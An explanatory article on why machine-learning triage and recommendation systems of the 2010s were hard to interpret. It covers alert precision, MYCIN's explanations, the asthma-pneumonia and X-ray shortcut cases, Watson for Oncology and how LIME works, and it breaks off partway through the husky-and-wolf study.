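# Explaining machine-learning triage and recommendation systems of the 2010s: opacity, explanation methods and operator trust

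## What operators were shown, and why the systems could not explain it

During the 2010s, hospitals, welfare agencies, security teams and intelligence services began to hand part of their sorting work to machine learning, in which a computer fits a model to past cases and uses it to score new ones. Many of these tools were triage systems, which scored or ranked cases so that staff would attend to some before others. Others recommended a film, a product or a line of inquiry. The research field of explainable AI grew up in response to a common complaint that operators, the people who receive the output and have to act on it, got a score or a flag with little or no reason for it.

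A hospital nurse is one such operator. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US vendor of health-record software, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software recalculates a score between 0 and 100 every fifteen minutes for patients in the emergency department and on the wards, and alerts staff when the score is high (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). A nurse who gets an alert has to decide whether to leave patients who certainly need something to check on one who may be fine.

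An intelligence analyst has a similar problem with less time pressure. Software searches a mass of data and recommends activity to investigate. The analyst decides which items to pursue and which to report as evidence. Gunning and Aha gave this case in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) as one reason for the US defence research agency's work on explanation. They noted that the algorithms often produce false alarms, which the analyst must weed out.

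Analysts in security operations centres, the teams that watch company networks for intrusions, work through a queue of alarms that their tools raise all day. Some alarms come from hand-written rules and others from learned models. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) studied how analysts see these alarms and concluded that future tools should make them interpretable and meaningful.

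### From score to alert

Most of these models output a numerical score rather than "ill" or "well". Somebody at the hospital or the vendor picks a threshold, and the system raises an alert only when a score meets or exceeds it. Nearly everything the operator experiences depends on that threshold and on how rare the condition is.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are developing sepsis. At the chosen threshold the system flags 80% of the ill patients, which gives 40 true alerts and 10 missed cases. It also flags 20% of the 950 healthy ones, which gives 190 false alerts. The nurse sees 230 alerts, of which 40 are real. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true, here 40 out of 230, or about 17%. In general, if *p* is the share of patients who are ill, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the share of healthy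 patients flagged, then

precision = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but misses more ill patients. If the stricter threshold catches 60% of the ill and flags 10% of the healthy, the nurse sees 30 true alerts and 95 false ones. Precision rises to 24%, but the number of missed cases doubles to 20. The rarity of the illness affects precision at least as much. With the original threshold and 200 ill patients instead of 50, there would be 160 true alerts and 160 false ones, so half of all alerts would be real even though the model had not improved.

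Developers usually advertise a third figure, the AUC. It is the chance that the model scores a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold or on how rare the condition is, so it is convenient for comparing models but a poor guide to what operators will experience on a shift. Wong and colleagues tested the current version of Epic's model at four US health systems. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, while Oregon Health & Science University had 0.85. But at thresholds that caught 60% of cases, precision was lower in Cleveland (20%) than in Oregon (26%), because sepsis occurred in only 1.8% of hospital encounters in Cleveland, compared with 6.4% in Oregon.

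The same score can also mean different things at different hospitals. Catching that 60% took a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a patient who scores 25 would set off an alert in Michigan but not in Atlanta. Measured precision also depends on the unit of counting. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a precision of 14.5% for the same product when each hospital stay counts once, but about 4%, or some 24 false alerts for every true one, when each score counts separately.

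An operator in this position needs a way to tell the good alerts from the bad ones, but the 230 bare alerts all look alike.

### Programs that could print their reasons

Earlier decision aids had offered more. In the 1970s a group at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system that advised physicians on infections and the drugs to treat them. Expert systems apply rules that their builders have collected from specialists. Under MYCIN's Rule 009, for example, if an organism was gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and round, there was strongly suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.8, that it was *Neisseria*. The builders assembled every rule from a library of 60 parts, each with an English template, so the program could turn any rule into a readable sentence.

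Explanation began as a debugging aid. According to the project's own history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the rule in use as programming code, and the team realised that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to physicians. Randall Davis then expanded this into two commands, WHY and HOW, which let a user move around a stored record of every goal and rule in the consultation.

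*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a session that shows how the commands work. When the program's fifteenth question asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, the physician types WHY. The program displays Rule 037: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, so if the patient did not catch it in hospital, it probably belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY displays the rule one level up, which uses the family to identify the organism. HOW goes down a level instead. For the finding about oxygen, it displays Rule 027. For the gram stain, it replies only "You said so" and gives the number of the question the physician had answered.

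The explanation consists of the rules the system actually ran, not a reconstruction made afterward. It therefore has a high degree of what researchers now call faithfulness, meaning that it describes what the model computes.

Explanations from rule-based systems could still be thin. Clancey describes this problem in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, after trying to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule forbade tetracycline for children under eight, but the program did not include the medical reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. MYCIN might also bring up alcoholism before steroids only because somebody had entered the alcoholism rule first. Gunning and Aha likewise judge that explanations from this generation of systems fell short of what users needed, and that the systems were too brittle for real-world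 complexity.

Even so, a specialist had written the tetracycline rule, and a reader could find out why, whereas a learned model may have no such reason to find. Finding the reason for the rule might take time, because, as Clancey adds, physicians often cannot say why the rules they follow are correct.

### Where the opacity came from

A training procedure adjusts a learned model's numbers until its predictions best fit past cases, so nobody writes the model's rules. People call the model a black box when they cannot follow how it gets from input to output, but the term covers several obstacles that have little in common, and removing one may not remove the others.

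Size is the most familiar. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

log-odds of illness = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ.

In an invented model, a fast pulse adds 0.7 to a patient's score and a raised lactate level, measured by a blood test, adds 1.1. A patient with both scores 1.8 more than a patient with neither, which multiplies the odds of illness by about six. A nurse could do this on paper. Raised lactate adds 1.1 for every patient, so "raised lactate counts for this much" is a complete and true description of its effect in the model.

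Suppose a model has 500 decision trees, each six questions deep. Each tree can end in 64 different leaves, each holding a number, so the whole model can have 32,000 leaves. To score one patient, a computer easily works through up to 3,000 yes-or-no comparisons and adds up 500 leaf values, which is far too much for a person to follow. The inputs also interact. One tree may use lactate only for patients over 60 with low blood pressure, and another may use it with a different cut-off for patients who have just had surgery. The effect of lactate therefore depends on the rest of the patient's record and can't be given as a single number. In 2022, Epic replaced a version of its sepsis model based on logistic regression with a more complex one based on trees.

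Regressions and single trees are not always easier to read than neural networks, though. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that a linear model with very many inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A model is readable only if a person can hold its calculation in mind, and any type of model can exceed that limit.

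Some models would be hard to interpret even if they were small, because people have no names for what their parts represent. A neural network receives a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as about 150,000 brightness values, and a weight on one of those values doesn't correspond to anything a radiologist has a word for.

Recommender systems of the period had the same trouble in a form that is easier to see. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, set out the method that did well in a public contest to predict film ratings for Netflix. The training data is a huge table of users and films, mostly empty, with a star rating wherever somebody has rated something. The method gives every film *i* a list of numbers *q*ᵢ and every user *u* a list *p*ᵤ of the same length, typically 20 to 100 numbers. It then predicts the missing ratings as

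predicted rating = μ + *b*ᵢ + *b*ᵤ + *q*ᵢ · *p*ᵤ.

The first three terms are easy to explain. In Koren and colleagues' example, the average rating μ is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than average, and a critical user named Joe tends to give 0.3 less, which makes 3.9. The last term is the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results. If there are only two positions, with *Titanic* at 1.2 and −0.5 and Joe at 0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the prediction rises to 4.1 stars. That extra 0.2 is the personal part of the recommendation, and nobody can put it into words without knowing what the two positions stand for.

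One can sometimes guess what a latent factor represents. In the Netflix data, the strongest factor had lowbrow comedies and horror films at one end and serious films with strong female leads at the other. Other factors, Koren and colleagues write, may be "completely uninterpretable". Rotating every film's and every user's list of numbers by the same angle leaves all the dot products, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. So nothing in the ratings alone makes the training procedure line up its axes with comedy, violence or anything else a viewer would recognise.

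Researchers have tried to link latent factors to features that people can recognise. The survey *Explainable Recommendation* (2018) describes a method that extracts product features from written reviews and ties each factor to one of them, so that the system can show a customer which feature made the match. In *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* (2017), Datta, Kovaleva and colleagues left the recommender unchanged and trained a second model to predict each film's latent factors from its genre, keywords and other public facts. They then replaced the real factors with the predicted ones and measured which facts changed the predicted rating most. To test the method, they invented users whose tastes they knew. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with those tastes, it scored 0.75 when each user had three planted preferences and 0.22 when each had ten. Datta and colleagues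 suspect that part of the error lies with the recommender, which may not have learned the tastes.

Even a small model with named inputs can fail to explain its output in the way an operator would want, because training rewards associations whatever their source. In Lipton's example of a model that predicts flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity, since the people most at risk may also be the most likely to get the vaccine. Someone who concludes from a positive weight that vaccination causes flu has read the weight correctly but mistaken an association for a cause. The standard medical example is a pneumonia model that gave asthmatic patients a lower risk of death because hospitals had treated them more aggressively.

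A model can be opaque because its vendor keeps it secret, even when its mathematics is simple. According to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, the first version of Epic's sepsis model was a penalised logistic regression, a type of regression whose training keeps the weights small. Few kinds of machine-learning model are easier to read, but this one was proprietary. Epic could have removed much of the opacity by publishing the weights, without any advance in explanation methods.

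Even a hospital that holds a full description of a model may show its nurses only a number and a coloured bar. Lipton gives the example of a doctoral student who asks an adviser where to submit a paper and is told only the name of a conference. The adviser may well be right, but the student cannot combine the answer with what she already knows. A nurse with a bare score has the same problem. She may know that the patient has just run up the stairs, but she cannot tell whether the score depends on pulse.

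### Readable models and explanations after the fact

One broad response is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to see how each input affects the output. The other is to keep the complex model and add a post hoc explanation, in which a separate method, applied after training, explains a prediction.

Neither term is precisely defined. In January 2026 *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* still called interpretability an ill-defined concept. Two of Lipton's distinctions, which remain in use, matter for operators. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the entire calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and step makes sense separately. A regression on 400 named laboratory values is decomposable but too large for anyone to simulate. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) concludes that one has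 to look at the particular model to judge whether it is simple enough, because the label "linear regression" or "decision tree" does not settle the question.

A post hoc explanation comes from a method separate from the predictive model, so even a fluent explanation may misstate how the model reached its prediction. MYCIN's explanations did not carry this risk because they printed the rules the system had used.

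Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, such as why this patient scored 62. A global explanation concerns the whole model, including which inputs it uses, how it uses them, and where it tends to go wrong. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a set of slides for the US defence programme, lists the questions that users of opaque systems could not get answered. "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" are local, while "When do you succeed?" and "When do you fail?" are global. Answering the local questions, even for many outputs, may not answer the global ones. "When can I trust you?" seems to need both kinds of explanation.

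### Trust and reliance

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists acceptance and persuasion among the MYCIN team's motives for explanation, alongside understanding, debugging and education. The reasoning was that physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do, so they sometimes need to be persuaded that the advice is sound. Persuasion is reasonable when the advice is sound, but it is harder to justify when a system's alerts are wrong five times out of six.

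Trust is an operator's belief that a system is accurate and fit for the task, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the operator does with the system's advice, which they usually measure by how often decisions follow it. The two can differ. A nurse, for example, may doubt the alerts but follow them anyway because overriding one means filling in a form. Overreliance is following wrong advice, while appropriate reliance is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

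Of the 230 alerts from the invented hospital, 40 were true. If following an alert means starting antibiotics, a clinician who trusts the system and follows 90% of all alerts gives the drugs to 36 ill patients and 171 healthy ones. A warier colleague, who can partly tell good alerts from bad, follows 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, and so treats 32 ill patients and 38 healthy ones. The second clinician misses four more cases but spares 133 people needless treatment. Which record is better depends on how much harm a missed case does, and missing sepsis can be fatal. But only the second clinician adds anything to the system's own sorting. An explanation that merely made both clinicians more confident in the alerts would make the second behave more like the first.

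Lipton points out that if trust means confidence that a model performs well, accuracy figures are enough and no explanation is needed. Lipton's more useful suggestion is to ask which cases a model gets right, as well as how often it is right. If the model makes mistakes only where people would too, there is no expected loss in handing over the decision. There may always be a gain from keeping a person in charge if the model fails on cases that people find easy, provided that the person can recognise those cases when they come up.

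## Documented cases of faults that opacity hid

A model can predict past cases accurately and still contain a fault that would harm future patients. The asthma and pneumonia case comes from a US research project of the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. This saves money and is safer for low-risk patients, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

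### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still judged the networks too risky to use on patients and used logistic regression instead.

The warning had come from another model, a program that learned readable rules and was less accurate than the neural networks. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Rich Caruana, who had trained the neural network, describes what followed in a conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017). The team took the rule to the project's doctors, who said the pattern was probably real. Doctors consider asthma a serious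 risk factor, so asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight into hospital, and often into intensive care. Asthmatics also pay more attention to their breathing and tend to seek help earlier. Because of this earlier and more intensive care, they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

The rule was therefore true of patients who had received that care, but the project's aim was to use the predictions to decide who should receive it. A hospital that sent asthmatics home because of their low scores would have withheld the treatment that made the scores low.

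Nobody directly observed this mistake in the neural network itself. The team reasoned that if the rule learner had learned the pattern, the more accurate networks must have learned it too. This is very likely, and they could have checked by running the same patient records through the network with asthma switched on and off. They also knew of several possible repairs, such as removing asthmatics from the training data or dropping asthma as an input.

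The team decided against using the neural network because it might have other faults that the rule learner had missed. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending them home. The team could test the network only for faults they already suspected. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight, which the team could change to zero or a positive number.

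### The 2015 re-analysis

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a model they hoped would be both accurate and readable. The dataset covered 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 (about 11%) died. It had 46 inputs for each patient, including age, heart rate, laboratory results and chest X-ray findings. They trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352.

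They used a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M:

*g*(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

Here *y* is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, E[*y*] is the predicted probability of death, and *g* converts that probability to log-odds. The constant β₀ sets the average risk. Logistic regression uses fixed weights, so if age is entered as a number, every extra year adds the same amount to the log-odds. In the additive model, each input has its own curve *f*ⱼ, which can take any shape. The curve for age is flat up to about 50, climbs steeply from the late sixties and levels off at around 90. Each *f*ᵢⱼ covers two inputs jointly, and a reader can view it as a heat map. One heat map shows that cancer raises the risk most in the youngest patients.

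A reader can calculate a prediction by adding up one value from each curve. An average risk of about 10% corresponds to log-odds of −2.2. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If every other term were zero, the total would be −0.85, which is a 30% chance of death.

The training procedure first fits a curve for each input. It then looks for pairs of inputs that would help explain the remaining errors, ranks them and keeps the best. The 46 inputs form 1,035 possible pairs, of which the final model used ten. This left 56 graphs, few enough for a person to review them all.

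The GA2M reached an AUC of 0.857 on the test patients, compared with 0.846 for random forests (a method that averages many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The differences are small, and the comparison did not include a neural network. In the 1990s the networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, and the same lead here would put them roughly level with the GA2M. Their much larger lead, 0.86 against 0.77, was on a dataset that the re-analysis did not use.

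The second graph in the published display showed a history of asthma again lowering the risk score. Caruana and colleagues explain that an expert can repair this by deleting the term or by redrawing the graph so that asthma raises the score. Deletion is simple because training shifts every graph to average zero over the training patients, so removing one doesn't push predictions up or down overall.

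Redrawing the graph is harder to justify with numbers, because somebody has to choose how much risk asthma should add. The data cannot supply the figure, since the asthmatics in it had mostly received fast, intensive care. Withholding that care to find out would be unethical, as Caruana (2017) notes in the slides *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*. Testing on past patients will not help either, because asthmatics did die less often, so a corrected model should look slightly less accurate on the old records than the faulty one.

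The slides also advise against dropping asthma from the data before training. A model trained without it may attach part of the same misleading pattern to another input, such as wheezing, where a reader is less likely to recognise it. It is better to let the model learn the pattern from asthma itself and then edit it.

In the other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care was the cause here too. The 1990s project had not noticed either pattern. This oversight is the best support for the earlier decision to hold back the networks, although it is again an inference that the networks had also learned these patterns.

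The heart-rate graph showed no patients with a heart rate between 40 and 120, because the hospitals had entered zero for everyone whose rate was normal or unmeasured, which was 91% of patients. Risk jumps at age 67, perhaps because people retire and their insurance changes, and appears to fall after age 100, probably because there were so few patients that old.

Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on what the model is for. In the 2017 abstract, Caruana notes that an insurer setting prices would want to keep it, because asthmatics who receive the usual care die less often. Judging the pattern therefore requires knowing both what the model has learned and what decision it will inform.

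Reading every graph also becomes impractical as models grow. In the same 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M with 3,956 inputs to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was about as accurate as the best opaque method they tried, but it had more than 4,000 terms. For each of three patients, the researchers displayed the six terms that contributed most to the score. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning, the largest contribution came from 40 earlier hospital stays. This explains the score well enough, but a mistaken term that affects only a few patients could go unnoticed for years.

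### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

An image has no column labelled "asthma" to inspect. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a neural network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays would work at hospitals whose images were not used to train it. Their 158,323 images came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

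| Training images | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both sources appeared far better than the models trained on one source only when the researchers mixed the two sets of test images. When they tested it on each source separately, its AUC was 0.733 for the NIH and 0.805 for Mount Sinai, almost the same as for the single-source models.

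The AUC measures how often a model scores a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. In the mixed set, about nine in ten pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five of the others came from the NIH. A model that could only tell the two hospitals apart would therefore rank most pairs correctly. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

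The network could easily have done this. When the researchers trained a network to identify the hospital an image came from, it was correct for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source.

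Zech and colleagues built artificial training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital, to show that differences in pneumonia rates caused the problem. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for the NIH, which kept the overall rate at 5%, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This experiment is stronger evidence than the original comparison, in which the hospitals also differed in their patients and in how they labelled images. The Indiana figures are imprecise, though, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

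Restricting a model to one hospital may not remove such cues. A network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency-department images from its ward images every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

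### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detection

Two years later, a more extreme form of the same weakness appeared in models for detecting COVID-19. Many developers had taken all their COVID-positive images from one collection and their negative images from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; journal version 2021) examined what such models learn.

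DeGrave's team could not simply test the published models. DeGrave told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*) that researchers usually share instructions for building a model instead of the trained model, and that the same instructions can produce many different models. The team therefore built a typical model and many variations on it. Their results apply to this way of building models and do not establish that any particular published model had the fault.

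DeGrave and colleagues built their first dataset in the common way, combining 112,120 images from the NIH, all without COVID-19, with 408 images from an online collection assembled largely from figures in scientific articles. The second dataset was meant to be cleaner, with both positive and negative images from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from it but only 0.76 on the Spanish images. For models trained on the Spanish data, the AUC fell from 0.995 on new Spanish images to 0.70 on images from the first dataset. The models lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing. Simpler models did no better. The drop persisted when the team counted as positive only those Spanish patients in whose X-rays a radiologist saw signs of the disease.

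To find out what the models were using, the researchers made saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that most affect the output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the left-right markers, the edges of the picture, or arrows that journal authors had drawn on the figures. The team also trained a second type of network to turn negative images into convincing positive ones and vice versa. This network changed the lungs, but it often added or removed markers as well.

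They then tested the markers directly by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. In the negative image, the swap raised the model's log-odds of COVID-19 from −13.86 to −0.01, which took the probability from about one in a million to about one in two. The positive image changed less, with its log-odds falling from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of almost 99%. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had much smaller effects. These results come from one pair of images, but they establish that the marker changes the model's output, which a heat map can only suggest.

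DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut if the same shortcut works there. Their networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in both datasets. If either is correlated with COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model can use it and still pass the test. Zech and colleagues had described a version of this problem that arises from treatment. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube. It could do well at every hospital and yet miss the untreated patients in the emergency department, who still need a diagnosis.

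### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology was a commercial product that recommended treatments for individual cancer patients. It sorted the options into those it recommended, those worth considering and those it advised against, and linked to supporting medical literature. This appeared to give doctors more of a reason than a score alone would.

Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, trained IBM's Watson to give treatment advice. IBM promised "individualized, evidence-based treatment options" that drew on those specialists' experience, according to Healthcare Innovation's *IBM Watson’s Shortcomings Investigated in STAT Report*. Several doctors told STAT, a medical news site, that relying on one hospital biased the system. STAT's investigation, published in September 2017, also found that Watson still had difficulty learning about different forms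 of cancer. Doctors abroad complained that it favoured American patients and methods of care, as quoted in Slashdot's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*.

In July 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM slides from the previous summer, which described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" by Watson and attributed them to its training. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, engineers and Memorial Sloan Kettering doctors had trained it on a small number of hypothetical cases instead of real patients' records, and its recommendations reflected the views of a few specialists.

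IBM maintained that Watson's cancer treatment advice rested on data from real patients. Advisory Board (2018) reported that IBM also said the software covered 13 cancers and was used by 230 hospitals. A year earlier, STAT had put the number of hospitals at a few dozen. IBM had answered critics of the wider Watson business by saying it was pleased with the pace of growth, in a statement quoted by Boing Boing (2017), which did not address the quality of the medical advice. Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, notes that no patients were harmed.

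This evidence is weaker than the X-ray studies because it consists mainly of complaints and leaked slides, and "multiple examples" could mean five bad recommendations out of fifty or out of fifty thousand. It does illustrate a different sort of opacity. An oncologist can often recognise a bad treatment without knowing how the software arrived at it, but could not see whose judgement the recommendation reflected. Links to articles would not have revealed this, because an article can support a treatment without being the reason the software put it first.

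### How common such faults are

Cases like these show that hidden faults occur and how people found them. They can't show how common such faults are, because researchers write up the faults they find, and models that no one examined are left out. DeGrave and colleagues saw the same drop with the Spanish data, which was meant to be cleaner, so the problem is not limited to the worst way of collecting images. But two datasets are too few to show how common it is.

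In a later interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana estimated that every model ever trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are wrong for its intended use. He has examined many such models, but he is also a leading advocate of readable models, and he gave no count in the interview that others could check.

Later work on COVID-19 images suggests that whether a dataset contains shortcuts depends heavily on who collected it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes small models that each detect one known shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness or contrast between the positive and negative images. The models detected both differences in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. DeGrave and colleagues had taken their Spanish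 positives from one of those three and combined them with negatives from a separate collection. A clean result covers only the shortcuts that researchers thought to test for, the same limitation as testing a neural network for asthma alone.

It is also unclear whether an explanation would have caught these faults in time. In the pneumonia project, the warning came from a readable model of the whole dataset and from doctors who had time to discuss it. A clinician who saw "asthma: lower risk" beside one patient's score might have objected, or might have assumed that the prediction had a sound basis. Zech and colleagues found the reversed emergency images by looking at the X-rays themselves. With the COVID-19 models, saliency maps helped researchers who already suspected a shortcut, had many maps to compare and could edit the images to check. Some of the maps highlighted the lungs, and a radiologist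 who saw only one of those would have had no reason to doubt the result.

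## How the explanation methods work

The saliency maps that helped expose shortcuts in COVID-19 models are one type of feature attribution. Feature attribution is a post hoc method that gives each input a number for its share in a prediction. Other post hoc methods describe a change to the input that would have changed the output, or show similar cases. Most of the methods below were published between 2013 and 2017 and are still in use.

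An invented sepsis model with two inputs illustrates how the methods differ. A patient with normal lactate and normal blood pressure has a 10% risk. Raised lactate alone increases the risk to 20%, low blood pressure alone increases it to 15%, and both together increase it to 45%. The hospital's software sends an alert when the risk reaches 25%, and a nurse has received one for a patient with both findings.

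On their own, the two findings add 10 and 5 points to the risk, but together they add 35. The remaining 20 points come from the combination, so there is no obviously correct way to decide how much of the total is due to lactate. Attribution methods disagree partly because they divide such joint effects differently.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates a complicated model with a small linear one that has to be accurate only near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to use only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on decision trees, neural networks and even a vendor's secret model, as long as the user can run that model on new inputs. The procedure has five steps.

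1. LIME rewrites the case as a list of parts that a person can recognise, each marked 1 for present or 0 for absent. In a text the parts are words. In a photograph they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes many altered copies by switching off random parts. A superpixel that is off turns grey.
3. It runs the original model on every copy and records the output.
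4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. It fits a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from the 1s and 0s, using no more than *K* parts. The weights of those parts are the explanation.

In symbols, *f* is the original model, *x* the case, *z* an altered copy and *z*′ that copy's list of 1s and 0s. LIME looks for the small model *g* that minimises

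Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)]² + Ω(*g*), with π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²).

The sum runs over all the copies. *D* measures the distance between a copy and the original, and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. Ω penalizes complexity, here by ruling out any model with more than *K* parts.

In the sepsis example, each of the two findings either keeps the patient's value or is "off", meaning set to normal, so there are four possible copies. No linear model fits all four, because raised lactate adds 10 points when blood pressure is normal and 30 when it is low. If the four copies count equally, the best fit gives lactate 20 points and blood pressure 15. If each finding that is off divides a copy's weight by four, the figures become 26 and 21. With a very narrow kernel they approach 30 and 25, the amounts by which this patient's risk would fall if that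 finding alone were normal. Each pair is a reasonable summary of the same model, but a nurse who sees "lactate: 26" cannot tell how much the number depends on the kernel width.

The user also has to choose how to divide the input into parts, how many copies to make, how to measure distance and how many parts to display. Ribeiro and colleagues report that explaining one prediction took under three seconds for a model of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 copies on a laptop, but about ten minutes for a large image network. The copies are random, so two runs on the same patient can give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME's output.

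LIME's explanations cannot show some kinds of model behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Greying out patches one by one will not reveal this, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. LIME's linear model may also fit the original model poorly, even close to the case being explained. LIME can measure the fit on the altered copies it makes of that case, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing the result to the user.

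A LIME explanation covers only one case, so SP-LIME chooses a few cases that together give a picture of the whole model. It explains many cases and gives each input feature an importance score, which is higher the more explanations the feature appears in. It then picks cases one at a time, each time taking the one whose explanation adds the most important features not yet covered. A person with time to read ten explanations gets ten with little overlap, but all ten could still miss a fault that affects only a few patients.

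### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues first tried LIME on a program that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism". The program correctly sorted 94% of the messages held back from training. For one message, however, the explanation gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

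The researchers deliberately built a bad image model for a test with people. They trained it on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the model labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the model's predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the model had called a husky on snow a wolf, and a wolf without snow a husky. The researchers asked whether the students trusted the model to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then saw the same images with LIME explanations, such as a picture of the misclassified husky with only the snowy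 patches visible, and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators independently judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

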